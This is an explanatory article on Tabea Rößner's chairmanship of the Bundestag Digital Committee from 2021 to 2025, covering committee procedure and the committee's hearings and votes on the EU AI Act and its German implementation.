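# Tabea Rößner as chair of the Bundestag Digital Committee, 2021 to 2025, and artificial intelligence

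## The committee, its chair and how the agenda was set

Tabea Rößner is a German journalist and Green politician who chaired the Digital Committee (Ausschuss für Digitales) of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, from December 2021 to early 2025. She worked as a freelance journalist for the broadcasters Hessischer Rundfunk, RTL and ZDF until she entered the Bundestag in 2009. She sat on the culture and media committee until 2017, then on the committee for legal affairs and consumer protection, and left parliament in 2025 without standing again. In an activity report for 2021, addressed to fellow Greens, Rößner put consumer protection ahead of her other policy fields. She counted as a great success the "cancellation button", which lets people end a contract made online with one click and which she had first proposed years earlier. She had also led a working group on digital policy,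 where she followed the debates on the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online platforms. The report mentions AI once, in a list of subjects she had discussed on panels and with associations. When the Greens nominated her as chair that December, she was a specialist in media and consumer law for whom AI had been a side subject.

Most of the Bundestag's detailed work happens in standing committees like this one. Their members review bills before the full parliament (the plenary) votes, question ministers and officials, and recommend decisions that only the plenary can take. Each parliamentary group (Fraktion), formed by members of one party or of allied parties, gets seats according to its size. Membership lists appear in three sets of the Bundestag's verbatim minutes, *Wortprotokoll der 29. Sitzung* (2023), *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023) and *Wortprotokoll der 57.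 Sitzung* (2024). The seat numbers changed only slightly, when Die Linke lost its status as a parliamentary group and then returned as a smaller unit with fewer rights.

| Full members | 8 February 2023 | 13 December 2023 | 21 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CDU/CSU | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Greens | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| FDP | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AfD | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Die Linke | 2 | – | 1 |
| Outside any group | 1 | 2 | 1 |

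The SPD, the Greens and the FDP governed together until their coalition broke up in November 2024. Until then, they could win any committee vote with their 19 seats, five of which belonged to Rößner's party, the Greens.

### What the rules let a chair do

The parliamentary groups share out the committee chairs in proportion to their size. If they can't agree on who gets which, they take turns picking from the remaining chairs, as they did for the 2021 to 2025 term. Rößner followed Manuel Höferlin of the FDP, who stayed on as a substitute member.

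Under *§ 59. Rechte und Pflichten des Vorsitzenden* of the Bundestag's Rules of Procedure, the chair prepares, convenes and presides over committee meetings and carries out the committee's decisions. The chair calls speakers in the order in which they ask for the floor, with some regard for balance between the parties. The chair has disciplinary authority over guests and spectators, but not over fellow members of parliament. If a meeting becomes disorderly, the chair may interrupt it but needs the agreement of the parliamentary groups to end it. Other provisions let the chair set meeting dates within parliament's timetable and name rapporteurs, the members who prepare a subject for the rest, unless the committee decides otherwise.

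Most of the chair's control depends on other people's consent. In a 1999 ruling that the Bundestag keeps with its rules, parliament's procedure committee held that chairs are first among equals. Where the rules give them no power, they depend on the will of the committee's majority, and they have to respect what the group coordinators have agreed. The coordinators (Obleute) speak for each parliamentary group in a committee and meet under the chair's lead to plan how a meeting will run.

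The coordinators also settle the agenda in these talks. The Federal Constitutional Court described the practice in 2024 when it rejected the AfD's complaints about committee chairs (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Erfolglose Organklage bzgl der Besetzung von Ausschussvorsitzen im Deutschen Bundestag*, 2024). The committee's secretariat, which takes its instructions from the chair, proposes an agenda, and the coordinators' vote decides it. A chair can't run the office against the majority or the coordinators, and can't refuse to carry out a decision even if it seems unlawful or politically indefensible.

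The Bundesverfassungsgericht also noted that chairs must stay neutral between the parties in their official work. By custom they hold back when the committee debates substance, and it is not unusual for them to hand the meeting to their deputy while they speak. They are also supposed to speak for all the groups in the committee when they represent it in public, for instance to trade associations and experts. So if the minutes record few opinions from Rößner, that is weak evidence that she had none.

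### How a subject reached the agenda

The agenda for 8 February 2023, the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 29. Sitzung* (2023), went out under Rößner's name and gives a good idea of the usual mix. It had 18 items, or 16 without the opening announcements and "any other business" at the end. The committee had taken up three of the 16 itself. The other 13 were referrals: two items with bills, four motions (all from the AfD), five reports and strategies that the government had sent to parliament, and two EU papers on defence.

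Other committees had the lead on all thirteen items, meaning they handled them and reported to the plenary. The Digital Committee only had to give an opinion on each, due on the day of the meeting. The chair and the coordinators therefore had little say over whether the subjects came up, but they could choose which ones to discuss. For that afternoon the coordinators picked one, an AfD motion on digital public services, and gave it a single round of three minutes per group. The other twelve were scheduled for a vote or a formal note without discussion.

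The Digital Committee rarely took the lead on a bill. One exception was the government's bill to implement the Digital Services Act in Germany, which had its first reading in the plenary on 18 January 2024. The Digital Committee led on the bill, and fourteen other committees gave opinions. On 21 February it held a broadcast public hearing, where invited experts made statements and answered members' questions. At the hearing, more than two years into the term, Dirk Freytag, president of the trade association Bundesverband Digitale Wirtschaft, remarked that this was the first law of the term on which the committee led.

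According to the Bundestag minutes, Rößner began the hearing by explaining its fixed pattern. The committee had sent out a joint list of questions, and the experts' written answers were already online. Nine experts then had five minutes each. After that, every parliamentary group, and Die Linke, got five minutes for questions and answers, starting with the largest group. Rößner said she would shorten the later rounds if time ran short, which is about as much discretion as a chair has in a hearing.

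Government reports come before the committee in two ways. A strategy or an annual report that the government submits to parliament is referred to the committee, like a bill. An agenda item titled "report by the federal government on" a topical matter is usually an own-initiative item (Selbstbefassung), a subject the committee takes up without a bill or motion from the plenary. Committees may do this under § 62 of the Bundestag's rules for questions in their field. On 8 February 2023 the committee used this rule to hear the government on a legal dispute with Twitter. A report on a planned data institute was also listed as an own-initiative item, but the coordinators postponed it to the next sitting week.

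It could also invite outsiders this way. At the same meeting Ronan Costello, Twitter's head of government affairs for Europe, answered questions about the company's plans for the Digital Services Act. The coordinators had agreed on five minutes for his opening statement, and Rößner cut it off after six minutes and twenty seconds. Three weeks later the committee held a public hearing on "chat control", the EU proposal to have private messages scanned for images of child abuse. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2023) for 1 March lists that hearing as an own-initiative item too. These items are a better guide to what the committee cared about than the referred ones, which mostly reflect what other committees were working on.

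### The meeting of 13 December 2023

The committee also took up AI on its own initiative, most clearly at a meeting five days after EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act.

The AI Act is the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, proposed by the European Commission in April 2021 and adopted in 2024. It sets duties according to risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, reading employees' emotions at work. High-risk uses, in hiring for example, carry extensive duties, and most other uses carry light ones or none. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, like the one behind ChatGPT. All developers of these models have some duties, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" have more. The December 2023 deal set the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 computing operations in training, but allowed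 for other criteria, such as the number of users. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act, checking whether AI systems on the market comply. According to the Bundestag minutes, the German government had not yet decided in December 2023 which authority would do this in Germany.

The meeting began at 3 p.m. and had to finish by 5 p.m., because several parliamentary groups were meeting then. Four of the 17 agenda items were the committee's own: a session with Volker Wissing, the minister for digital affairs and transport, and government reports on the AI Act negotiations, on a joint AI initiative with France and Italy, and on the government's AI action plan. The coordinators had met that morning, and Rößner read out what they had agreed, including how many minutes each side would get.

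The committee began by voting on ten items without debate. Two were large health bills. The sponsors of a request to discuss them had withdrawn it for lack of time. Another item was a technology assessment report on AI and distributed ledgers (shared databases of the blockchain type) in public administration. It was the only referred item that day on which the Digital Committee led, and the committee recommended that the plenary take note of it.

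Two items came off the agenda. The coordinators had postponed the report on the AI action plan, and a CDU/CSU motion on the railways was delayed because the lead committee had withdrawn its request for an opinion.

That left the AI Act and the initiative with France and Italy, which the coordinators had joined into one debate. The economics and justice ministries had three minutes each to report on the negotiations, and two rounds of questions followed, with three minutes per group in each. The item on the joint initiative had not been on the list for public debate, so the committee first took a vote to open it. Visitors could then sit in, though a lack of capacity ruled out a livestream before the minister's session. Wissing was due at 16:15 for two rounds of five minutes. There was time for only one, and Rößner closed the meeting at 16:52. (In the minutes his session stands before the AI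 debate, since they follow the numbering of the agenda.)

Of the four items on AI that day, the committee debated two, approved one without debate and postponed one. The coordinators had planned the agenda and lack of time largely determined the rest, so the outcome was not Rößner's ranking of the subjects.

At the start of the meeting, Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU complained that new amendments to the federal budget had arrived at 13:30 that day and that the committee would never vote on them. Rößner agreed that this was not in order, but said that the papers and deadlines came from the Budget Committee and that she could only report the displeasure back to it.

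The committee also wrote down a rule for its advisory members, who belong to no parliamentary group and may speak but not vote. Each may ask questions once per debated item, for half the time a group gets and for two minutes at most. The AfD voted against the rule, and one of the members concerned protested. The rule also lets advisory members learn the results of the coordinators' meetings but not receive the minutes. Those minutes would be the best evidence of who asked for the AI items and who wanted one of them postponed. Since even advisory members don't receive them, outsiders have only the outcome that Rößner read out.

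### Open and closed meetings

The Digital Committee could vote to open the item on France and Italy to the public because § 69 of the Rules of Procedure allows a committee's majority to decide whether to meet in public, either permanently or for a particular subject. For most of Rößner's time as chair, the committee met in private unless it voted to open an item.

The date of that decision comes from Hansjörg Durz of the CSU, a member of the committee at the time and its chair since 2025. He told the journalist Ermert, in *Digital Committee meets in private*, that a resolution of 25 January 2023 had made closed meetings the norm and that only a further resolution could open individual items. Durz was then defending his own committee's preference for closed meetings and had reason to stress continuity, but the documents fit his account. The committee held a regular meeting on that date, according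 to the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2023) for its 28th session. Two weeks later Rößner announced that the coordinators wanted two future items in public, and the committee voted on each. One of them, a report on a proposed network levy for online services, is listed as public in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung* (2023), while the next item on that agenda, a report on the data institute, is not.

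The committee's practice in its first year is less clear. Ermert writes that a change to the Rules of Procedure under the coalition had made public committee meetings common. Johannes Schätzl, an SPD member of the committee before and after the 2025 election, told her in reply that it had not met in public in the previous term either. Both may be right, since the committee could have started out more open and changed course in January 2023, or opened individual agenda items to the public from the beginning.

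The published minutes of the committee's meetings on 8 February and 13 December 2023 include the closed parts word for word. For the 80th meeting, on 29 January 2025, when Rößner was still chair, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025) is an extract that covers only the two open items.

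## What the committee did on AI

The Digital Committee led the Bundestag's work on the AI Act, though it did not usually lead on the subjects that reached it. Its influence was limited because the negotiations took place in Brussels. The European Commission had written the draft, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments settled the text. The economics and justice ministries negotiated for Germany, while the digital ministry handled the parallel talks on AI in the G7.

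The committee could therefore only hear experts in public, question the ministries, and recommend that the Bundestag give the government a formal opinion under Article 23(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The government must take such an opinion into account when it negotiates in Brussels, but can depart from it.

### September 2022: how much should the Act cover?

On 26 September 2022, about nine weeks before ChatGPT came out, the committee held a public hearing on the draft AI Act. The deputy chair, Anna Kassautzki of the SPD, opened it in Rößner's place. The hearing's title also mentioned competitiveness and blockchain. Jürgen Geuter of the design studio ART+COM said AI and blockchain had no serious overlap, and most of the other experts focused on AI.

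Much of the argument was about scope, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022). Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI who stood in for the industry association KI Bundesverband, said the draft's definition of AI covered all statistical methods, so a program that averaged two numbers would count. He also expected nearly every application to be classed as high-risk, since even a web search could in theory cause psychological harm. Joachim Bühler, who ran the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, put the high-risk share at 5 to 15 percent. Neither told the hearing where his estimate came from. Glauner was reading the wording as broadly as possible, and he said the member states had already started to narrow it.

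Michael Backes, who headed the CISPA research centre for information security, welcomed the Act but agreed that the definition was much too broad. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, wanted it to stay broad. She said simple systems can also do serious harm, citing a basic Dutch system that a court had stopped on human rights grounds. She added that a narrow definition would give companies a reason to choose simpler technology to escape the rules.

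The experts also disagreed about who should check high-risk systems. Under the draft, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems would certify themselves, and facial recognition was the main exception. Bühler compared this to children marking their own dictation and wanted independent testing for the whole category. His members would be selling those tests, but Oliver Suchy of the trade union confederation DGB, which did not sell tests, also objected to creating a high-risk category and then letting the providers police themselves.

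Suchy also asked for a clause that would let member states pass their own rules on AI at work. Angela Müller wanted rights for the people affected by AI systems, whom the draft didn't mention, and a public register of every AI system that a public authority uses. She warned against exempting national security. The final Act lets member states give workers stronger protection, and gives people a right to complain and, in some cases, a right to an explanation, but it exempts national security. It is hard to credit the hearing with any of this, because the German government had already proposed the clause on work, as Suchy himself said, and already supported the register.

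General-purpose AI got little attention. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, offered to say more about it if anyone asked her, but nobody did in the first round of questions. Jonas Andrulis, founder of the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha, which built large language models, told the committee that a few providers of general-purpose systems would soon replace many specialised ones. When the FDP asked whether the draft strengthened or weakened his company, he said it was more likely to weaken it. Geuter, citing the researcher Gary Marcus, said that deep learning had largely reached the end of its conceptual development.

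### May 2023: who answers for a language model?

By the hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023, this neglected subject had become the main one. The three European institutions now had different texts. The Commission's draft didn't deal with generative AI, the member states wanted the Commission to write rules for it later, and two committees of the European Parliament had just voted for detailed duties on foundation models, as people then called the large models behind products like ChatGPT.

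Eight experts and two officials spoke, with Rößner in the chair. They disagreed most over whether the duties should fall on the company that builds a model or the one that puts it to use.

Andrulis argued against regulating what he called a base technology. In the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), he compares the draft to a rule that makes computer manufacturers responsible for nasty letters written on their machines. He said that Aleph Alpha could neither foresee nor control what customers did with its models, and that every new requirement took energy a small company needed for inventing things. He accepted that customers need transparency, and complained that American providers no longer published how their models worked. His company stood to gain from light rules on models, so his testimony is better evidence of what a European developer feared than of what the rules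 would have cost. When Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP asked for a figure, Rasmus Rothe, who chaired the KI Bundesverband, said nobody knew yet because the requirements changed every few months.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, shared some of these worries. Small companies can't absorb the fixed costs of compliance as large ones can, so careless rules could leave the market to Google and Microsoft. But he did want minimum standards for every model, covering the quality of training data and safeguards against hateful content, since experiments had shown that ChatGPT could write a hate campaign together with the code to spread it. He wanted most duties to apply only where someone used a model for a high-risk purpose such as medicine or hiring, because a model has perhaps a million possible uses and it makes little sense to assess them all in advance.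 Hacker also wanted companies along the chain to have a right to information from each other, because none of them alone knows enough to comply.

Hacker and Andrulis agreed that the use of a model matters most, but disagreed about whether the model itself should have to meet minimum legal requirements. Gerhard Schabhüser, vice-president of the federal cybersecurity agency BSI, sided with Hacker and favoured limited rules for the model itself.

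Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute went further. She said foundation models carry certain risks wherever they are used, such as bias, privacy violations and misinformation. She compared the model to clay, the finished application to a vase, and the user to the vase's buyer. The supplier must make sure the clay isn't poisonous, the potter decides what to make of it, and the buyer can still hit somebody over the head with the vase. She argued that all three should therefore be liable. Her analogy is a good answer to Andrulis's comparison with a computer, because a flaw in a model passes into every product built on it, while a computer has no part in what a letter says. It is less helpful for deciding how to split the liability.

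Catelijne Muller also returned, and answered the objection that some of the requirements were technically impossible. She said that if nobody could build a car with brakes, we would give up the car, not the brakes. She thought developers could foresee more than they admitted, because OpenAI had described the risks of GPT-4 in some detail. A system that makes things up is foreseeably a poor choice for medical diagnosis. Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke asked whether authorities should test foundation models and high-risk systems before release. Muller said yes, and wanted a third party to assess them.

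Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner, told the committee that he had asked ChatGPT for his own CV and it had described him, a computer scientist, as a lawyer. He said the error was harmless in his case but would be less so for someone applying for a flat or a job. Christian Kellermann, a labour researcher, reported OpenAI's estimate that language models would affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers. He warned the members not to rely on such studies, because the databases behind them capture too little of what people do at work. Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam pointed out that providers' terms of use already regulated their customers in practice, sometimes by making them solely responsible for the output.

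Rothe's association wanted €300 million for computers on which German companies could train models. Rothe called that a good start, while Doris Weßels, a professor of business informatics in Kiel, called it a drop in the ocean.

The final Act is closest to Hacker's scheme, since it sets graded duties for general-purpose models and doesn't label them all high-risk. But other people were making the same proposals in Brussels at the time, and the Bundestag minutes record no decision that the government could have taken to the negotiations. The committee did plan to hear from the government about the negotiations again two meetings later, and to invite someone from the Commission.

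### November 2023: two motions and a summit

The committee voted on two opposition motions about the AI Act in November 2023, a few weeks before the last round of negotiations. Die Linke's motion came first, on 8 November, with Kassautzki presiding. It proposed a formal opinion under Article 23(3), which made it the strongest instrument the committee handled in these debates. Die Linke asked the government to push for an authority that would check high-risk systems before they reached the market, to have all foundation models classed as high-risk, to oppose biometric identification and emotion recognition, and to give more weight to the climate.

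Petra Sitte, who presented the motion, used all three of her minutes and left the government no time to answer. She sat on the research committee, where groups simply make statements, and didn't know that in the Digital Committee questions and answers share one time limit. Kassautzki gave the government two minutes at the end to answer.

Every other group rejected the motion, for different reasons. Parsa Marvi said the SPD agreed with much of it, including the labelling of AI content, but thought it was too early to name a German authority because the final text was not yet known. Rößner, speaking for the Greens, objected mainly to the blanket high-risk label for foundation models. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU saw only bans in it, and gave the example of a project in southern Germany that used emotion recognition to help autistic children. Funke-Kaiser called the motion hostile to technology,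 and the AfD feared it would harm small companies.

Anna Christmann, the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, answered the committee's questions for the ministry. She was also a Green substitute member of the committee. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), the government wanted each sector's existing authorities to supervise AI in that sector, and would decide later whether Germany needed new ones. The committee asked the ministry for a supplementary report by the first full week of December, the week in which negotiators in Brussels reached their deal.

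A week later the committee discussed the AI Safety Summit, which the British government had hosted on 1 and 2 November, together with a CDU/CSU motion for a more innovation-friendly AI Act. Daniela Kluckert, a junior minister in the digital ministry, reported that ministers from 28 countries had attended and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair an international panel of experts. Marvi raised the criticism that the summit had focused on distant dangers and neglected present ones. Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP asked how much the participants had discussed opportunities. The officials acknowledged that the effects of current models also needed monitoring and that the summit had mainly been about risks. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked whether Germany would set up an AI safety institute, as Britain and the United States were doing, and Kluckert said none was planned.

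The hardest questions were about facial recognition. The government wanted to ban its use in public places in real time, but not afterwards, when police search recorded footage. Domscheit-Berg asked whether "afterwards" meant a minute later or the next day. Malte Büttner of the justice ministry said it began once the recording was complete, and she replied that this could be a second later. She worried that cameras could store every demonstration and that police could run their lists over the footage the following day. Armand Zorn of the SPD, a member of the governing coalition, admitted that the exchange had made him suspicious and asked whether a judge would have to approve such searches. He got no clear answer. When Domscheit-Berg returned to the subject in the second round, Büttner said that German law would require a judge's approval, depending on how serious the intrusion was, and admitted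 that the AI Act couldn't fully rule out what she had described.

This is probably the best example of what the committee could achieve by asking. It got a more precise statement but did not change the policy. The same happened with independent testing, which Bühler, Suchy and Catelijne Muller had all recommended. In the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), Christmann says the government still opposed making outside checks before release the general rule for high-risk systems, and saw no need to change its position.

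The committee then recommended that the Bundestag reject the CDU/CSU motion as well, so neither motion gave the government a position to take to Brussels.

### December 2023: the deal and the initiative with France and Italy

The agenda for 13 December listed a "joint AI initiative with France and Italy" without explaining it. This was almost certainly the paper on the AI Act that the German, French and Italian governments had drawn up in November. The paper proposed regulating the uses of AI and leaving foundation models to codes of conduct. Developers would have to publish basic information about each model but would face no penalties at first.

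The committee had heard the outline of this policy on 15 November. Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU had read in the press that Germany was joining France to resist stricter rules for foundation models, and asked what the government wanted. Christmann said it wanted to separate the development of models from their application. Developers would have to meet transparency requirements, and the core of the Act would apply to uses. Joana Cotar, who belonged to no group, cited Bengio's accusation that Germany and France were endangering the Act to protect national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Christmann replied that the government wanted a quick agreement and the best conditions for developers in Europe. Her reply didn't deny the accusation, and it fits what Andrulis had asked for in May, though it doesn't prove that he got it by lobbying.

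The groups' statements in November show how they divided over the matter at the heart of the initiative:

| Group | On foundation models | Die Linke's motion | CDU/CSU motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | Transparency, including about copyrighted training data | Against | Against |
| CDU/CSU | Judge the specific use; make it easier to build models in Europe | Against | For |
| Greens | Flexible rules, graded by risk as in the Digital Services Act | Against | Against |
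| FDP | Avoid overregulation; praise for the government's line | Against | Against |
| AfD | Avoid overregulation in general | Against | Abstained |
| Die Linke | Class all of them as high-risk | For | Against |

On this question the FDP stood closer to the opposition CDU/CSU than to its coalition partners. Both parties wanted to regulate how people use the models rather than the models themselves. The SPD and the Greens leaned towards the position of the European Parliament, which wanted binding duties for developers. Concerns about civil rights kept the FDP from voting with the CDU/CSU, and Mordhorst said the motion neglected those rights.

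The negotiators had reached a deal by the time the committee discussed the initiative. The deal put binding duties on the developers of all general-purpose models, which the three governments had tried to avoid, and kept codes of practice as a way to meet those duties. The committee could ask the ministries to explain the result but could no longer change it. Domscheit-Berg, who had pressed the ministries hardest, could now speak only once in the debate, for a minute and a half, under the rule for advisory members in the Bundestag minutes.

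### May 2024 and after: who supervises AI in Germany?

The committee had more room for influence once the Act was finished, because each member state has to decide which authorities will enforce it. On 15 May 2024 the committee held a public hearing on these national choices. Germany's start-up association wanted as few national additions as possible. That is reasonable for small companies that sell across Europe, since an EU regulation is partly meant to spare them 27 sets of rules.

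The federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, went further and asked for a single office for complaints, an advisory council, and a ban on biometric identification by private companies in public places. The single office fits the start-ups' wish for simplicity. If each sector has its own authority, as the government had planned in 2023, a person who suspects that an algorithm turned down their loan has to work out where to complain. The ban is more contentious. The AI Act's ban on real-time identification in public covers only law enforcement, a gap that Catelijne Muller had pointed out to the committee in 2022. Closing it would be the kind of national addition that the start-ups opposed.

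The coalition broke up that November without passing an implementing law, and Germany missed the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its authorities. The next government's draft law made the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already regulates telecommunications, post and energy networks, the chief market surveillance authority and central point of contact. Bodies that already check particular products, such as medical devices, kept that task under the draft. This is more centralised than the arrangement Christmann had described to the committee in 2023, and closer to the single office that the consumer federation wanted.

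Meanwhile the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which would give these authorities the most work. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The first of these duties would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026.

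## What Rößner said about AI and consumer protection

Rößner spoke about AI both as committee chair, when she introduced subjects for the whole committee, including parties that disagreed with her, and as a Green politician, when she argued for positions in debates and interviews. Her statements as chair are easy to quote but are weaker evidence of what she thought, because a chair is expected to stay neutral.

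When the committee debated Die Linke's motion on the AI Act on 8 November 2023, Anna Kassautzki presided and Rößner spoke for the Greens. In a few minutes she took more positions on AI than in her opening statements at the 2023 and 2024 hearings combined. She still signed the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung* (2023) of that day, which recommended rejecting the motion, because signing was part of her office as chair. A week later, she signed the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung* (2023) on the CDU/CSU motion twice, as chair and as one of six rapporteurs. Each parliamentary group had supplied one rapporteur, so she was apparently also handling the AI Act for the Greens.

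### The opening statements

In her statement of 24 May 2023 introducing the hearing on generative AI, Rößner described a tension between two aims, according to the Bundestag minutes. Europe should encourage innovation and new business models, partly to keep up internationally, but it also had to control risks to fundamental rights, the rule of law, trustworthy products, consumer protection, data protection and security. She said clear rules should give legal certainty to the companies that make and use AI, and protect the people it affects.

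She then proposed generative AI "Made in Europe" as a guiding idea, which would stand for fair rules, careful and non-discriminatory handling of sensitive data, high standards of transparency and consumer protection, and effective supervision. Hardly any group would reject these aims, but the idea left open who should bear the duties, a question the experts were about to argue over.

Rößner's most specific request was that the committee keep copyright, data protection, media law and the planned AI liability directive in view and make sure they were consistent with the AI Act. Copyright and media law had been her subjects for years, so this part of the statement may be the closest to her personal interests. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha, who spoke next, wanted AI rules and copyright rules kept clearly apart. The two requests are compatible, since separate laws can still be consistent. But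 Andrulis was worried about extra duties in the AI Act, and Rößner's call for consistency left open whether there should be any.

Rößner's second statement, on 15 May 2024, opened the hearing on Germany's national choices under the finished Act. Most of it set out a timetable. She said Germany was very early and in good time, which later proved too optimistic. Near the end, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), she asked for legal certainty and solutions with little bureaucracy for companies, so that innovation remained possible. She also asked for a supervisor with real clout that would fit in well with the bodies already enforcing Germany's other digital laws.

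Consumer protection comes up in that statement only when Rößner welcomes the speaker from the consumer federation vzbv. She was probably introducing a hearing on administration and leaving the consumer case to that expert. Her opening statements did not necessarily set out her personal programme, so the omission is weak evidence that she had lost interest in consumers within a year.

Limiting bureaucracy and having a strong supervisor can conflict, though a single competent authority could serve both aims. Rößner did not name one. The Bundestag passed the implementing law on 12 June 2026, after she had left parliament, and gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which already coordinates supervision of online platforms under the Digital Services Act. The internet industry association eco (2026) welcomed that role and the absence of requirements beyond the EU's, but complained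 that the agency's coordination centre has no authority to issue instructions. By eco's account, the law limits bureaucracy for companies as Rößner had asked, but it is less certain that the supervisor is as strong as she wanted.

### Regulation and small companies

Rößner defended the AI Act mainly on economic grounds. In the plenary debate on 13 October 2023, where she and Tobias Bacherle spoke for the Greens, she said that Europe needed conditions that encourage innovation, including a legal framework that creates legal certainty. She also said that common standards put competitors on an equal footing. She called demands for deregulation "anachronistic", according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023).

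Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU had made the main objection at the start of that debate, which was that start-ups and medium-sized companies don't have the large legal departments of international technology companies, so the same paperwork costs them more. She added that well-known AI companies had announced they would leave if the Act went too far.

Rößner gave a fuller answer in the committee on 8 November, after Kemmer complained that Die Linke's motion consisted only of bans and regulation. Rößner agreed that it was about regulation, but said companies wanted clear rules too. She said surveys suggested that only about 15 percent of companies used AI, and she expected more to try it once the legal position was clear.

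Andrulis had given this some support in May, when he told the committee that uncertainty was making his customers hold back. But he blamed the AI Act's changing drafts and deliberately vague terms. Finishing the law would end the redrafting, though the terms would stay vague unless the final wording was clearer. Even with legal certainty, a small company may be unable to afford to comply, a problem Rößner did not address in her committee speech.

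### Foundation models and copyright

Rößner partly accepted another common objection, that the law should regulate uses and not models. According to the Bundestag minutes for 8 November, she approved of the draft's distinction between applications, with stricter requirements in education and at work, and opposed a blanket high-risk label for foundation models. She wanted a balanced solution that was more flexible and could adapt to future developments. On the details, she endorsed the proposals of the Greens in the European Parliament, which she compared to the graded approach of the Digital Services Act.

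The CDU/CSU also cited the Digital Services Act in its own motion, which the committee rejected a week later. Under that law, all online platforms have some duties and the very large ones have more. The CDU/CSU drew on the upper tier and wanted documentation duties for foundation models to apply only to very large developers. Rößner didn't say what small developers should have to do, and the comparison with the Digital Services Act alone doesn't answer that. The final AI Act has both tiers for general-purpose models, which is at least the structure she had pointed to.

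She did not comment in that speech on self-regulation through codes of conduct. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP, who spoke directly after her, said the really important step was the code the G7 countries had just agreed on. Germany, France and Italy proposed such codes for foundation models in a paper that became public only later that month, so her speech can't be read as a reply to it. Other Greens took positions on the paper, but their positions are not evidence of hers.

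Her position on copyright in training data is only slightly clearer. She said she agreed with the Green members of the European Parliament on copyright too, but did not say what they wanted. Parsa Marvi of the SPD had just called for developers to disclose their use of protected works, and Rößner began by saying that the Greens saw Die Linke's motion much as he did, so she probably supported disclosure. It is not clear from the speech whether she also wanted authors to be paid.

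Rößner was already familiar with copyright. In her activity report for 2021, she called the last big copyright reform one of the greatest challenges of that term and said a fair balance between rights holders, users and platforms had absolute priority. Language models upset that balance because developers can train them on protected works that the authors never offered for that purpose.

The German government preferred to treat copyright as a separate matter. Anna Christmann of the economics ministry told the committee on 8 November that the EU would review its copyright directive in 2026, and that this would be an important time to look at what AI had changed. The AI Act still requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. An author can learn from the summary whether a large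 collection of texts went into a model, but the Act doesn't give the author a right to payment.

### Labels, deepfakes and facial recognition

Rößner was more direct about labelling AI content. She told the committee that the labelling duties in the draft were important because generative AI made it faster to produce and launch disinformation campaigns. She said the duties could still be improved but didn't explain how. She also wanted everyone to have access to the technology and to use it in an informed and self-determined way, so she backed the motion's call for training in companies and more media literacy in schools.

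The AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a form that machines can detect, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. As adopted, the Act had these duties start on 2 August 2026. People who run disinformation campaigns have no reason to label their content, and even honest labels may not help much. iRights.Lab (2026), a Berlin think tank, asked in its newsletter whether labels would appear so often that people would click them away like cookie banners. It was also still unclear which companies the duties would cover and what a label had to contain.

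Rößner did not specifically mention deepfakes in the committee speech or in her long interview about platforms the following spring. Her support for labelling covers them in part, but doesn't show what she thought about other remedies, such as criminal penalties or a right to have a faked picture removed.

In her one sentence on biometric surveillance, Rößner said that "we" rightly wanted to ban some applications, such as facial recognition in public places and emotion recognition. She did not distinguish between live recognition and searches of recorded footage, even though Petra Sitte of Die Linke had opened the debate by asking the government about such searches. It is therefore unclear whether Rößner wanted to ban both. She also did not respond to Kemmer's example, raised minutes earlier, of emotion recognition that helps autistic children.

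The bans in the AI Act are narrower than her sentence suggests. The Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It therefore allows Kemmer's project, but also software that analyses customers' emotions during hotline calls, which Lina Ehrig of the vzbv described at the 2024 hearing. Companies may use such software if they meet the Act's requirements. The ban on facial recognition in public covers live use by law enforcement and has exceptions.

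Rößner also said the Greens had long wanted a public register of the AI that public authorities use. The Act requires authorities to register only high-risk systems, and the entries on policing and migration are not public.

### Large platforms

*Die Macht der Internetgiganten (II)*, a MedienWirtschaft interview from spring 2024, is the fullest account of how Rößner thought about regulating technology companies. The journal introduced her as a Green member of parliament and chair of the Digital Committee, but she gave her own views. The questions concerned proposals by the media scholar Martin Andree and the law professor Karl-Nikolaus Peifer to weaken the hold of companies such as Google and Meta on digital media.

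Rößner said it was unacceptable for anyone to make money from unlawful content and that platforms had to remove it. But she disagreed that this required treating platforms as media companies. If they had editorial responsibility, they would have to check every item users post, which she thought was rather unrealistic. She preferred the existing principle, under which a platform has to act once someone reports the content.

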